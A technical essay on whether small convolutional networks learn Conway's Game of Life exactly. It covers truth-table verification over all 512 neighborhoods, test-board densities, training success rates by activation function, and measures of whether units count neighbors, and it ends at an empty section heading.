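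Rounding removes small errors before they can grow. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves this for units that output 1 when their input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the undisturbed inputs are whole numbers and the threshold lies midway between two consecutive whole numbers, a disturbance smaller than one half does not change the output. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, likens rounding to copying DVDs, which, unlike videotapes, do not get worse with every copy. Wei's network forces its cells into discrete states as it runs, and Wei reports that it learned Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, without drifting from the true sequence.

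### Random boards as a test

Researchers more often test Life networks on random boards. Whether this is as good as the full check depends on whether the boards contain every neighborhood. If each cell is live with probability d, independently of the others, a particular neighborhood with k live cells appears at a given position with probability

d^k · (1 - d)^(9 - k).

Bibin and Dereventsov tested each network on 100 random boards of 100 by 100 cells, a total of a million cells. Their random training boards had a density of 0.38. At that density, the rarest neighborhood is the one with nine live cells, which appears about 0.38^9 × 1,000,000 = 165 times in a million cells. The chance of missing any neighborhood is therefore negligible, and a perfect score is practically equivalent to passing a check of all 512 neighborhoods, although the test takes about 2,000 times as many evaluations.

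Gilpin trained on batches of 500 boards of 10 by 10 cells, with half the cells live on average, so each of the 512 neighborhoods appeared about 98 times per batch. Springer and Kenyon drew a new density between 0 and 1 for every board. Averaged over all densities, the formula gives each neighborhood with k live cells a share of 1/(10·C(9, k)), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of nine. The all-live and all-dead neighborhoods then each appear at a tenth of the cells, and the rarest neighborhoods are those with four or five live cells.

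This table gives the expected number of appearances of one particular neighborhood in a million cells:

| Live cells in the neighborhood | d = 0.5 | d = 0.38 | New density for each board | d = 0.0287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,953 | 13,537 | 100,000 | 769,000 |
| 3 | 1,953 | 3,117 | 1,190 | 20 |
| 6 | 1,953 | 718 | 1,190 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 1,953 | 165 | 100,000 | 0.00000001 |

A network's accuracy on a random board can differ from its accuracy on the table, even when the board contains every neighborhood. A network that gets only the all-live neighborhood wrong misses 0.2% of the table but 0.017% of the cells at d = 0.38. A network that wrongly predicts death for every live cell with two live neighbors misses 5.5% of the table and 8.7% of those cells. The two measures agree at 100%, but a lower score on a random board means little unless the density is reported with it.

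### Boards that have settled

The last column of the table uses the density of boards that have evolved for a long time. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, started boards at a density of 0.3 and ran them until they settled, which can take thousands of steps. They estimate a final density of 0.02872 for very large boards. *A Two-Player Game of Life* gives a settled density of about 0.0287 for any starting density from roughly 0.15 to 0.70.

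At this density, the formula predicts one all-live neighborhood in about 75 trillion cells. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that cells are independent. *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (2014) makes the same assumption when it estimates how density changes, and notes that this neglects correlations between sites. Those correlations are strong on a settled board. Cornu and Hilhorst describe what remains there as small separate objects, mostly of about a dozen types, which either stay the same or oscillate, nearly always with a period of two steps.

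Clustering makes some neighborhoods far more common than the formula predicts. For example, the formula predicts 0.6 appearances per million cells for a live cell with a 2x2 block in one particular corner of its neighborhood. If only a tenth of the live cells belonged to blocks, the true number would be about 700.

Other neighborhoods can't appear at all on a board made up only of still lifes, which are patterns that never change. In a still life, no dead cell has exactly three live neighbors, and every live cell has two or three (Elkies, 1997, *The still-Life density problem and its generalizations*). These conditions rule out the 56 neighborhoods that produce a birth and the 172 in which a live cell dies, leaving at most 284 of the 512.

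A network that copies its input would score 100% on a board of any size where no cell changes, but 55.5% on the table of all 512 neighborhoods. Oscillators add some births and deaths, but only in a few neighborhood arrangements. A network that always outputs "dead" would be right on 97% of the cells of a typical settled board.

Evolved boards are therefore a poor test of a network, though they are fine for demonstrating one. Ahmed and Davis validate their networks on 304 boards of 32 by 32 cells, which include evolved states and hand-picked still lifes, oscillators and gliders (small patterns that travel across the board). Whether these 311,296 cells include all 512 neighborhoods depends on how long the boards had evolved. Also running the networks on the table of all 512 neighborhoods would guarantee full coverage and take almost no extra compute.

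### What the errors reveal

If a network fails, the tally by count class helps to find the fault. The single-variable ReLU network from the previous section is useful for trying this out. It computes x = N + c/2 and answers "live" when z = 3 - 4·|x - 3| is positive. Here are three ways to damage it:

| Change | Errors | Where they fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of z raised from 3 to 5 | 98 | all 28 neighborhoods with N = 2 and a dead center, all 70 with N = 4 and a dead center | 80.9% |
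| Center weight lowered from 0.5 to 0 | 28 | all 28 with N = 2 and a live center | 94.5% |
| Top left weight raised from 1 to 1.5 | 28 | 7 of the 28 with N = 2 and a dead center, 21 of the 56 with N = 3 and a live center | 94.5% |

In the first case, the window for "live" is too wide and wrongly includes two whole classes, the same two that the tanh network gets wrong with a cutoff of zero. When a network gets every member of a class wrong, it probably treats the arrangements in that class alike but has a cutoff in the wrong place or gives the center the wrong weight.

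The second and third networks have the same score but make different errors. The network with the heavier corner gets only part of each affected class wrong, so it must be distinguishing between neighborhoods that have the same N and c. Listing the 28 neighborhoods it gets wrong shows that the top left cell is live in all of them. When that cell is live, x is too large by 0.5, so a dead cell with two live neighbors gets the x that a live cell with two should have, and is wrongly born.

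These patterns are clues, but they can mislead. Unequal weights can push an entire class across a cutoff if the class was already close to it. Scattered errors can also come from a network that never counts. If the template network from the previous section lost five of its 140 filters, it would make five scattered errors, each predicting a dead cell where the rule gives a live one, and the five neighborhoods need not share a live neighbor. A network that gets all 512 neighborhoods right has no errors to study, so finding out how it computes the rule takes other methods.

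### Two steps, three steps

Listing every input soon becomes impractical for networks that predict several steps at once. A cell's state after two steps depends on the 25 cells in the 5x5 patch centered on it, because its neighbors' states after one step depend on their own neighbors. For three steps, the patch is 7x7, or 49 cells.

| Steps predicted | Cells in the patch | Possible patches | Time at a million per second |
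|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 34 seconds |
| 3 | 49 | about 5.6 × 10^14 | 18 years |
| 4 | 81 | about 2.4 × 10^24 | 77 billion years |

The speed is roughly what Jia and Rinard measured for the larger of their aircraft networks, which handled its 860,672 inputs in 0.866 seconds on one processor core. An ordinary computer can therefore easily check two steps in full but not three, and no computer can check four.

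Random testing becomes unreliable even sooner. Bibin and Dereventsov used the same number and size of test boards for two steps as for one. A million cells can include at most 3% of the 5x5 patches, so a perfect score no longer means the network is right on all of them. A network that was wrong on 100 of the 33.6 million patches would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a million cells from random boards that are half live. Checking every patch would find the errors in half a minute.

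The alternative is to check each step separately. If a program runs a one-step network repeatedly and rounds the output after each step, checking all 512 neighborhoods once proves the result for any number of steps. But Springer and Kenyon's networks for n steps are stacks of n stages, each with its own weights, that pass unrounded numbers from one stage to the next. Passing the whole-board prediction test doesn't require those numbers to take particular values. A trained first stage might output 5 for a live cell, and the second stage's weights might be a fifth of their usual size to compensate. The stack would still predict every board correctly, but the second stage would probably fail a check that used zeros and ones as inputs.

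A stage-by-stage check therefore has to start by finding how the first stage represents live and dead cells. This means running it on all 512 neighborhoods and listing the values it outputs for each state. If there is exactly one value for each, the second stage can be run on the 512 neighborhoods built from those two values. The edges matter here too, because the padding in the second stage must use the value that means "dead".

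If the first stage outputs more than two values, the second stage has to be checked on more than 512 combinations. The tanh network gives 0 or 0.0834 for dead cells and 1.0621 or 1.1482 for live ones. Nine cells with four possible values each make 4^9 = 262,144 combinations, which can still be checked quickly. Passing on all of them would be conclusive. Some combinations may never occur on a real board, so after a failure we would need to check whether that combination can occur. Two copies of this network in a row are already known to fail on the block, which does occur on real boards.

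## Which networks learn the whole table

People who already knew the rule chose the weights for the hand-built networks. Training starts from random weights and often fails to find ones that work. Between 2020 and 2026, four groups trained very small networks on Life many times and counted how many runs ended with a perfect score. Depending on the network and the training settings, the result ranged from no runs to all of them.

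A few boards contain enough data to determine the whole table, so a shortage of data is not the obstacle. If each cell is live or dead with equal chance, about 3,500 cells are enough on average to show all 512 neighborhoods, and four boards of 32 by 32 contain that many. A program that records each neighborhood and its outcome then has the whole rule. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) reports perfect models of the rule after only a few board transitions, using a lookup table, a decision tree or a neural network that predicts one cell from its own state and its neighbors' states. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020), which takes up the challenge from Springer and Kenyon, treats the bits of the rule table as the unknowns. It considers the problem interesting only when the observed boards are more than one step apart.

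A convolutional network with 25 parameters is too small to store a separate answer for each of the 512 neighborhoods, so gradient descent has to find a compact form of the rule.

### Wider networks and lucky starts

In 2020, Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size, each on a million boards, and counted a run as a success only if the network reached perfect accuracy. Of the 64 minimal networks, 3 succeeded, or 4.7%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. When they tripled the number of filters in both hidden layers, more than half of the runs succeeded. Gilpin had already found that much larger networks consistently learn cellular automata.

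The triple-width network has six 3x3 filters and three 1x1 filters, for a total of 85 parameters. Ahmed and Davis give the total as 69, apparently by tripling 23, but each 1x1 filter in the wider network has six input channels instead of two.

TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020) quotes Springer's strict criterion, under which a network that fails even once has not learned the rules. Many different sets of weights compute Life, so the article is wrong to claim that a network could reach 100% accuracy only by converging on the hand-crafted ones.

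Springer and Kenyon explained the effect of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. On this view, a large network contains many small subnetworks, each with its own random starting weights. Training works when one of them happens to start near a solution, and the rest of the network ends up contributing little. A minimal network has only one such subnetwork, so training it usually fails.

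A rough calculation shows that this could produce an effect of the right size. The triple-width network's six 3x3 filters can form 15 different pairs. If each pair had an independent 3 in 64 chance of success, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. Three separate minimal networks side by side, each with the same chance, would give only 13%, which is far too low. The agreement with "more than half" is only suggestive, because the pairs share filters and so aren't independent, and the leftover filters must also not interfere.

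Springer and Kenyon also took the weights from the start or end of a successful run, flipped the signs of one to eight of them, and trained again. Flipping a single sign could make training fail, and more flips made failure more common. Adding random noise to the weights also impaired training. They concluded that the successful runs had depended on their particular starting weights.

Networks start with all the right signs too rarely to explain the successes, though. In the hand-built counting networks, the eight neighbor weights of a filter all have the same sign. Eight random weights agree in sign one time in 128, so two filters both do so one time in 16,384, far below the success rate of 3 in 64. If the successful networks also ended up with matching signs, then training usually has to flip some of the signs, and sometimes does.

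### The boards in the training set

Success also depends on the density of live cells on the training boards. When Springer and Kenyon gave all boards the same density instead of a mixture, minimal networks succeeded most often near 0.35, at a rate of 14%. They put the best density at about 0.38.

The next board gives a hint as to why. On a random board of density d, adding up the three live count classes gives the expected share of cells that are live at the next step:

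28 · d³ · (1 - d)⁵ · (3 - d).

This share peaks at 37% when d is 0.364. At d = 0.37, the input and output have the same density. Ahmed and Davis associate the best training density with the peak, while Bibin and Dereventsov associate it with the point where the input and output densities are equal. The two values of d are too close for these experiments to distinguish between them.

When the training boards mix all densities from 0 to 1, as in Springer and Kenyon's main experiment, only 14.4% of cells are live at the next step. A network that always outputs "dead" is therefore right on 85.6% of its training cells, compared with 63% at the density where the live fraction peaks. This makes it easier for training to get stuck on the constant answer, which fits the collapsed networks that Springer and Kenyon observed.

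Bibin and Dereventsov used a density of 0.38 in their 2024 study. They trained their 23-parameter network with either tanh or ReLU after the first layer, 100 times for each of ten optimizers (variants of gradient descent). For each optimizer, they first tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best. With Adam on random boards, 89% of the tanh networks and 24% of the ReLU networks succeeded. These rates may be slightly too high because they chose the learning rates using the same random boards as in the final runs.

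They mainly wanted to know whether one well-chosen board could replace the random ones. They filled a 32 by 32 board with patterns they considered critical, then reflected it horizontally and vertically to make a 64 by 64 board. Each patch therefore appears in four orientations, which should push the filters toward symmetric weights. Networks in this condition trained repeatedly on that one board, while networks in the random condition got a new board at every iteration.

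Here are the success rates for half of the optimizers, in percent:

| Optimizer | tanh, random boards | tanh, designed board | ReLU, random boards | ReLU, designed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 89 | 96 | 24 | 25 |
| AdamW | 89 | 99 | 21 | 24 |
| RMSprop | 89 | 82 | 23 | 28 |
| Adafactor | 92 | 69 | 3 | 6 |
| SGD with momentum | 60 | 95 | 15 | 29 |

For one-step prediction, the designed board had mixed results. With tanh, it raised the success rate for eight of the ten optimizers and lowered it for Adafactor and RMSprop. With ReLU, it raised the rate for all ten, but some gains, such as Adam's single extra successful run, could easily be chance. It also slowed many of the successful runs. With tanh and AdamW, the average run took 313 epochs (passes through the training data) on random boards and 8,992 on the designed one. Bibin and Dereventsov suggest that one-step Life is too easy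 for the choice of board to matter much. For two-step prediction, the designed board had a clear advantage. With tanh, Adam and a network that feeds its output back in, it raised the success rate from 44% to 81%.

In the test, the successful networks were right even on neighborhoods missing from the designed board, so they must have applied what they learned from some arrangements to others.

### Activation functions that turn back

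ReLU and tanh never decrease, so a network needs at least two such units with opposing effects to switch its output on and then off again. Later studies tested activation functions that can both rise and fall.

Ferenc, Górka and colleagues (2025), in a paper in the proceedings *Computational Problems of Electrical Engineering 2025*, compared ordinary convolutional networks with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs. Where an ordinary network multiplies a number by a weight, a KAN passes it through a curve whose shape training can change. They trained twelve architectures ten times each and counted the runs that reached 100% accuracy. These are seven of the twelve:

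| Network | Parameters | Perfect runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, ReLU | 12 | 0 |
| One filter, PReLU | 13 | 3 |
| Two filters, ReLU | 23 | 3 |
| Four filters, ReLU | 45 | 7 |
| Eight filters, ReLU | 89 | 7 |
| KAN, one filter, two layers | 54 | 8 |
| KAN, two filters, three layers | 140 | 10 |

PReLU works like ReLU, except that it multiplies negative numbers by a trainable slope instead of replacing them with zero. The 13-parameter network has one filter, one PReLU and a final sigmoid. If the slope is positive or zero, neither the PReLU nor the sigmoid decreases as its input increases, and the network can't compute Life, for the reason given in the section on hand-built networks. So if the three successful runs learned the whole rule, their slopes must have become negative during training. A negative slope makes PReLU's graph V-shaped, so it can measure how far the count is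 from the middle of the live range.

The KANs succeed because of their later layers. Each input cell is 0 or 1, so any curve applied to it is equivalent to a weight and a bias. The curves' nonlinearity helps only when they act on sums of cells. A single-layer KAN with a sigmoid therefore reduces to one weighted sum and one cutoff, and it failed all ten times.

The 23-parameter ReLU network averaged 81.3% accuracy over its ten runs. Three of them scored 100%, so the other seven averaged about 73%, almost exactly the score a network would get on half-live boards by always answering "dead". The two failed runs of the 54-parameter KAN averaged 98%. At a Warsaw workshop in April 2025, Michalski, Ferenc and Górka (2025) had already concluded in *Convolutional Kolmogorov Arnold Networks as an accurate alternative to Convolutional Neural Networks* that both kinds of network can recover the rule.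 In the runs counted here, the small ordinary networks recovered it less often than the KANs.

Ahmed and Davis published the most direct comparison in June 2026. They kept Springer and Kenyon's minimal architecture, Adam and the batches of eight boards, generated new boards with a starting density of 0.5, and tried ten activation functions in 16 runs each. Here are the eight functions without trainable parameters:

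| Activation function | What it does | Decreases anywhere? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | x² | yes | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | yes | 15 of 16 |
| RootSquare | absolute value of x | yes | 8 of 16 |
| LeakyReLU | ReLU with a fixed slope below zero | no | 4 of 16 |
| CELU | ReLU with a curve below zero that levels off | no | 1 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | S-curve from 0 to 1 | no | 0 of 16 |
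| Tanh | S-curve from -1 to 1 | no | 0 of 16 |
| ReLU | zero below zero | no | 0 of 16 |

The functions that decrease somewhere succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, and the others in 5 of 80.

The square can pick out the middle counts with a parabola, as in the hand-built single-filter network. SiLU looks much more like ReLU, but it has a shallow dip just below zero, and the dip can do the same work. Take a single filter that computes s = 2x - 7.5, where x = N + c/2 is the combined count from the hand-built networks:

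| x | s | SiLU(s) | Next state in Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | -4.5 | -0.05 | dead |
| 2 | -3.5 | -0.10 | dead |
| 2.5 | -2.5 | -0.19 | live |
| 3 | -1.5 | -0.27 | live |
| 3.5 | -0.5 | -0.19 | live |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.31 | dead |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.23 | dead |

All three live classes lie below -0.15, and every dead class, including those outside the table, lies above it. One SiLU unit can therefore pick out the live range. Success rates can't show whether the trained SiLU networks do it this way.

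PolyKAN, in which each hidden channel learns its own quadratic, had the best results, succeeding in 128 of 128 runs. It also succeeded in 128 of 128 runs when Ahmed and Davis froze the weights of the 1x1 layers at their random starting values. They describe this as learning Life without learning any neural weights in those layers, though the 3x3 filters still trained and account for 20 of the 29 remaining trainable parameters. When they instead froze the quadratics and trained all the weights, the success rate fell to 78%.

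The best density also depended on the activation function. PolyKAN succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities, but in only 15 at 0.35 and 13 at 0.30, close to where Springer and Kenyon's ReLU networks did best. SiLU networks did best at about 0.5. Minimal ReLU networks succeeded too rarely to show a peak, and ReLU networks of double width did best at 0.40 and 0.60, succeeding in 5 of 16 runs at each. Every network failed at 0.95, where only about one cell in 65,000 is live at the next step and most batches therefore contain no live target.

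### Luck, shape or missing gradients

Ahmed and Davis present their result as an alternative to the lottery ticket view. If a minimal network fails with ReLU but nearly always succeeds with a square activation, the problem was the activation function's poor match to the rule, not the network's size. None of their 16 ReLU runs succeeded, but this does not contradict Springer and Kenyon, because at a true success rate of 4.7%, all 16 runs would fail 46% of the time.

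The lottery ticket view explains why two runs of the same network end differently, and why extra filters help when each start has a small chance of success. It doesn't explain what makes a start succeed, or why almost every start succeeds with a square activation. The mismatch explanation addresses the success of the square activation, but it does little to explain why 3 of the 64 ReLU runs succeeded and the other 61 didn't.

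The sign flips are weaker evidence for rare tickets than they seem, because a network can apparently be sensitive to flipped signs even when good starts are common. Ahmed and Davis repeated the experiment with several activation functions, and flipped signs hurt minimal SiLU networks the most. Yet SiLU networks succeed from 15 of 16 ordinary random starts.

The mismatch explanation also has a problem, because some functions that never decrease do quite well. The clearest evidence comes from three such functions that differ in their slope below zero. ReLU, with a slope of zero there, succeeded in none of 16 runs. LeakyReLU, whose default slope in PyTorch is 0.01, succeeded in 4 of 16. PReLU with its slope fixed at 0.25 succeeded in 59% of 128 runs. With a trainable slope, PReLU succeeded in 124 of 128 runs, and in all 128 when the 1x1 weights were frozen, although Ahmed and Davis note that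 it only occasionally became a function that decreases below zero.

A likely reason is that ReLU can cut off the gradient. The minimal network passes everything through a single 1x1 unit, h = ReLU(w1·u1 + w2·u2 + b), where u1 and u2 are never negative. If w1, w2 and b are all negative, h is zero on all 512 neighborhoods and stays zero under small changes to the weights. The gradient is then zero for every weight before the output unit, and training can adjust only the final bias, so the network keeps giving the same answer for every cell. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to start out positive or negative, one run in eight starts in this state, and others can reach it during training. An activation with a nonzero slope for negative inputs would preserve some gradient.

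This would also explain part of the benefit of width, since a network with three such units fails in this way only if all three go silent. Ferenc and colleagues' network has no ReLU after the 1x1 layer, which may be why it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with two ReLU filters. But their settings also differed in other ways, and ten runs is a very small sample.

Missing gradients can't explain the zeros for sigmoid and tanh, which slope upward everywhere. Here the studies flatly disagree: tanh networks succeeded in 89 of 100 runs for Bibin and Dereventsov and in 0 of 16 for Ahmed and Davis, and that is far beyond chance. Capacity isn't the difference, because the weights that Bibin and Dereventsov give for tanh also work with an extra increasing function on top, if the cutoff moves accordingly. Several training choices do differ:

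- Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only after the first layer and ended with a ReLU, while Ahmed and Davis used it in both hidden layers and ended with a sigmoid.
- The training density was 0.38 in one study and 0.5 in the other.
- With Adam, the tuned learning rate for tanh was 0.03, thirty times the 0.001 that Ahmed and Davis used for every function.

Of these, the learning rate seems most likely to have distorted the ranking. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so a bias that starts near zero needs at least 3,600 updates to reach -3.6 (one of the biases in the hand-built tanh network) at a rate of 0.001, but only about 120 at 0.03. Nobody seems to have tuned the learning rate separately for all ten functions, so the ranking by Ahmed and Davis holds only for one common setting. It shows that squares and SiLU work well without individual tuning, but not that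 tanh would fail with it.

### What counted as a success

All these rates depend on what each study accepted as a perfect score:

| Study | Boards in the test | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | random boards | perfect accuracy |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | 100 random boards of 100 by 100 | 100% accuracy |
| Ferenc and colleagues | test grids | 100% accuracy |
| Ahmed and Davis | 304 boards of 32 by 32, evolved from random starts or hand-picked | perfect accuracy at two updates in a row |

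Springer and Kenyon, Bibin and Dereventsov, and Ahmed and Davis did not run their networks on a list of all 512 neighborhoods, and Ferenc and colleagues do not mention doing so. This hardly matters for Bibin and Dereventsov, because their random boards almost certainly include every neighborhood.

Missing neighborhoods could matter for Ahmed and Davis, who used partly settled boards both to test their networks and to decide when to stop training. They ended a run once the network had been perfect on these boards for two updates in a row. A nearly correct network gets another chance to pass after each update, so if the boards lack a few neighborhoods, training can stop while the network is still wrong on those. Even a network that is right on all 512 may have outputs barely on the correct side of 0.5, because training stopped before it could push them further apart. Such cases can't explain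 a gap as large as the one between 15 of 16 and 0 of 16, but the 128 out of 128 result is based on boards that may not include every neighborhood.

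## Measuring whether a unit counts neighbors

Training almost never gives a 3x3 filter exactly equal weights for its eight neighbors, so it is more useful to ask how unequal the weights are, how unequal they can be while the network still follows the rule, and where the cutoffs fall. A researcher can compute all three exactly over the truth table.

### How much of a unit's variation the count explains

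Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit has the value

s = b + v·c + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + w8·x8,

where b is the bias, v is the center weight, and x1 to x8 are the eight neighbors (1 for live, 0 for dead).

In the truth table, every cell is live in exactly half of the neighborhoods, and knowing some cells tells you nothing about the others. A quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a variance of 1/4. Multiplying it by a weight w multiplies the variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. So over the 512 neighborhoods

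variance of s = (v² + w1² + ... + w8²) / 4.

The bias drops out because it shifts every value equally.

To find the part that N and c can't explain, let m be the average of the eight neighbor weights, and let d1 to d8 be their deviations from it, so that w1 = m + d1 and so on. Then

s = (b + v·c + m·N) + (d1·x1 + ... + d8·x8).

The first bracket depends only on N and c. The second averages zero within every count class: each neighbor is live in the same fraction of the class, N/8, and the deviations sum to zero. The first bracket is therefore the class average of s, and the second is whatever remains. The variance of the remainder is (d1² + ... + d8²)/4, which gives

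unexplained share = (d1² + ... + d8²) / (v² + w1² + ... + w8²).

Here is a filter with invented weights, not taken from any trained network:

```
1.05   0.95   1.10
0.90   0.50   1.00
1.00   1.05   0.95
```

The neighbor weights average 1.00. Four of them deviate from this by 0.05, two by 0.10 and two not at all, so the squared deviations sum to 0.03. The nine squared weights sum to 8.28. The variance is 8.28/4 = 2.07, of which 0.03/4 = 0.0075, or 0.36%, is unexplained.

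The filters in the hand-built counting networks have a share of zero. If all nine weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, as they are at the start of training in Springer and Kenyon, the expected share is 7/9, or 78%, because seven of the nine degrees of freedom in the weights are differences between neighbors' weights. The share is the same on random boards of any density d, since d(1 - d) replaces 1/4 in both variances.

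The formula no longer holds after the ReLU, but the unexplained share can be calculated directly as the average squared distance of the 512 values from the mean of their count class, divided by the total variance. The shares before and after the ReLU can be very different. The template from the section on hand-built networks, which responds only to the patch 010010001, has an unexplained share of 25.5% before the ReLU. Six of its eight neighbor weights are -100, so its sum mostly falls as N rises, and the weights alone would make it look like an imprecise counter rather than a pattern matcher. After the ReLU, its output is positive for only one neighborhood, and the unexplained share is 96.6%.

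### How unequal the weights can be

Suppose a unit ignores the center cell and has to separate three live neighbors from four on its own, with one hard cutoff. The three-neighbor patch with the highest weighted sum has its live neighbors at the three largest weights, and the four-neighbor patch with the lowest sum has them at the four smallest. So a cutoff exists only if the three largest weights sum to less than the four smallest.

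If every weight lies within a fraction δ of some common positive value, three live neighbors contribute at most 3(1 + δ) times that value, and four contribute at least 4(1 - δ) times it. The first bound is smaller than the second only if δ is below 1/7, or about 14%. For a cutoff between two and three live neighbors, 2(1 + δ) must be smaller than 3(1 - δ), so δ must be below 1/5.

The weights 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 are exactly at the first bound, since they differ from 7 by at most one part in seven. Three live neighbors and four can both give 24, so no cutoff separates them, even though the filter's output has a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbor count N. N explains 98.2% of the output's variance, leaving 1/56 unexplained. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any filter of this kind with a positive average weight and a smaller unexplained share has a cutoff that works. For a cutoff between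 two and three, the corresponding figure is 1/40.

Both bounds cover the worst case, so a filter outside them may still work. For example, seven weights of 1 and one of 0.1 have a share of 10%, but the three largest sum to 3 and the four smallest to 3.1. In doubtful cases, it's best to sort the weights and compare these two sums.

Bibin and Dereventsov argue that the first-layer filters should be symmetric about the center because the rule doesn't distinguish between neighbors, and add that random training boards don't easily produce such filters. But symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for counting. The invented filter above counts neighbors without being symmetric. A filter with 1.2 at every corner and 0.8 on every side is symmetric, but it can't separate three neighbors from four, because its three largest weights sum to 3.6 and its four smallest to 3.2. Mirroring the training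 board, as they did, does nothing to make the corner weights equal to the side weights.

The tolerance is smaller if the same unit also gives the center cell a weight. In the single-variable networks, the center weight is half a neighbor weight, and the sum for a live center with three live neighbors has to stay below the sum for a dead center with four. This is guaranteed if 3(1 + δ) + 0.5 < 4(1 - δ), which means δ must be below 1/14, or about 7%. The invented filter has deviations of up to 10%, but it still passes when the sums are compared directly, because its three largest neighbor weights plus the center come to 3.20 + 0.50 = 3.70, and its four smallest neighbor weights come to 3.80.

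All of this assumes that a single unit must separate the counts by itself. When a later layer adds several units together, their deviations can cancel. For example, if one filter has weights of 1.3 on four neighbors and 0.7 on the other four, and a second has them swapped, neither can separate three from four, but their sum is exactly 2N, provided the ReLU cuts off neither. Gilpin mentions a more extreme design in which separate first-layer filters check each cell of the patch. A filter that copies one neighbor has an unexplained share of 87.5%, about as far from counting as a random filter, but a second-layer unit that adds eight such filters, one per neighbor, computes N exactly.

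Near-equal weights are reasonable to expect in a network with one or two filters, but much less so in one with a hundred. If the first layer fails the test, the next step is to compute the share for the second-layer units from their values on all 512 neighborhoods.

### Plotting a unit by count class

The cutoffs are easiest to see on a plot with N on the horizontal axis, the unit's value on the vertical axis, and separate series for dead and live centers. Each of the 18 count classes has a bar from its lowest value to its highest, with a mark at the average. If every bar has zero length, the unit's value depends only on N and c. If the bars on either side of a supposed cutoff overlap, the unit has no such cutoff.

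The same plot for the network's final output should cross the live-or-dead cutoff four times:

- with a dead center, upward between N = 2 and N = 3, and downward between N = 3 and N = 4;
- with a live center, upward between N = 1 and N = 2, and downward between N = 3 and N = 4.

To see what slight inequality does, put the invented filter into the 17-parameter network, where it supplies x, and keep everything else, including z = 3 - 4·|x - 3|. These are the ranges that a plot would show:

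| N | c | x | z | Next state in Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | -5.4 to -4.6 | dead |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 to 1.60 | -3.4 to -2.6 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 1.85 to 2.15 | -1.6 to -0.4 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 2.35 to 2.65 | 0.4 to 1.6 | live |
| 3 | 0 | 2.80 to 3.20 | 2.2 to 3.0 | live |
| 3 | 1 | 3.30 to 3.70 | 0.2 to 1.8 | live |
| 4 | 0 | 3.80 to 4.20 | -1.8 to -0.2 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 4.30 to 4.70 | -3.8 to -2.2 | dead |

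The network classifies all 512 neighborhoods correctly, and all four crossings are where they should be, but the unequal weights reduce the margin. With equal weights, z is never closer to zero than 1, and here it comes within 0.2. The bars are longest in the middle of the plot because the variance of x within a count class is N(8 - N)/56 times the sum of the squared deviations. This variance is zero at N = 0 and N = 8 and largest at N = 4, so unequal weights spread x the most right next to Life's upper cutoff.

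A perfect score already guarantees the four crossings at the final output, so plotting that output adds only the spread and the margins. It doesn't guarantee crossings in the hidden units, so plotting those gives new information. In Bibin and Dereventsov's tanh network, the two hidden units change sign at N = 2.4 and N = 3.6 for a dead center, and at N = 1.8 and N = 3.2 for a live one. A researcher could read the rule's two thresholds from these plots.

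In some of the hand-built ReLU networks, the cutoffs arise only in the second layer, so the signal has to be plotted at each layer. The plot of a squaring unit, like those that Ahmed and Davis tested, may show both edges of the live range, so looking for one step per unit would misread it.

### Order, scale and sign

Two networks can have quite different weights and still compute the same function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists two obvious reasons. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, then dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the function.

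Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network would work just as well if its first filter's weights and bias were multiplied by ten, to 10 for each neighbor, 1 for the center and -30 for the bias, and its outgoing weight were changed from -10 to -1. Someone comparing raw numbers might then think that the two filters treat the center alike, since both have a center weight of 1. Rescaling changes raw variances and the height of a plot, but not the unexplained share or δ, because both are ratios.

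The activation function determines which of these freedoms a network has. Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling fails with sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. With tanh, flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

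*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that permuting the elements of a convolution kernel produces a different convolution rather than relabeling the old one. In Life, however, a network that gets the whole table right will still do so if the eight neighbor weights are shuffled the same way in every first-layer filter, because the rule doesn't depend on where the live neighbors are. There are 40,320 such shuffles. Averaging the filters of many training runs can therefore produce eight nearly equal weights even if no single run has them, so the measurements have to be made on one network at a time.

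A simpler mistake is to conclude that a unit with negative neighbor weights isn't counting. A unit whose neighbor weights are all -1 computes b - N. Since N is 8 minus the number of dead neighbors, this equals (b - 8) plus the number of dead neighbors, so the unit counts dead neighbors. Its plot slopes downward, and with a bias of 3 and no center weight, its ReLU output is positive when at least six neighbors are dead. The unexplained share is the same as for positive weights, but the comparison of largest and smallest weights has to use their absolute values. The unit's effect on the next layer also depends on its outgoing weight. If that weight is negative, the unit's contribution rises as live neighbors are added.

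### Why a probe can find a count that nobody uses

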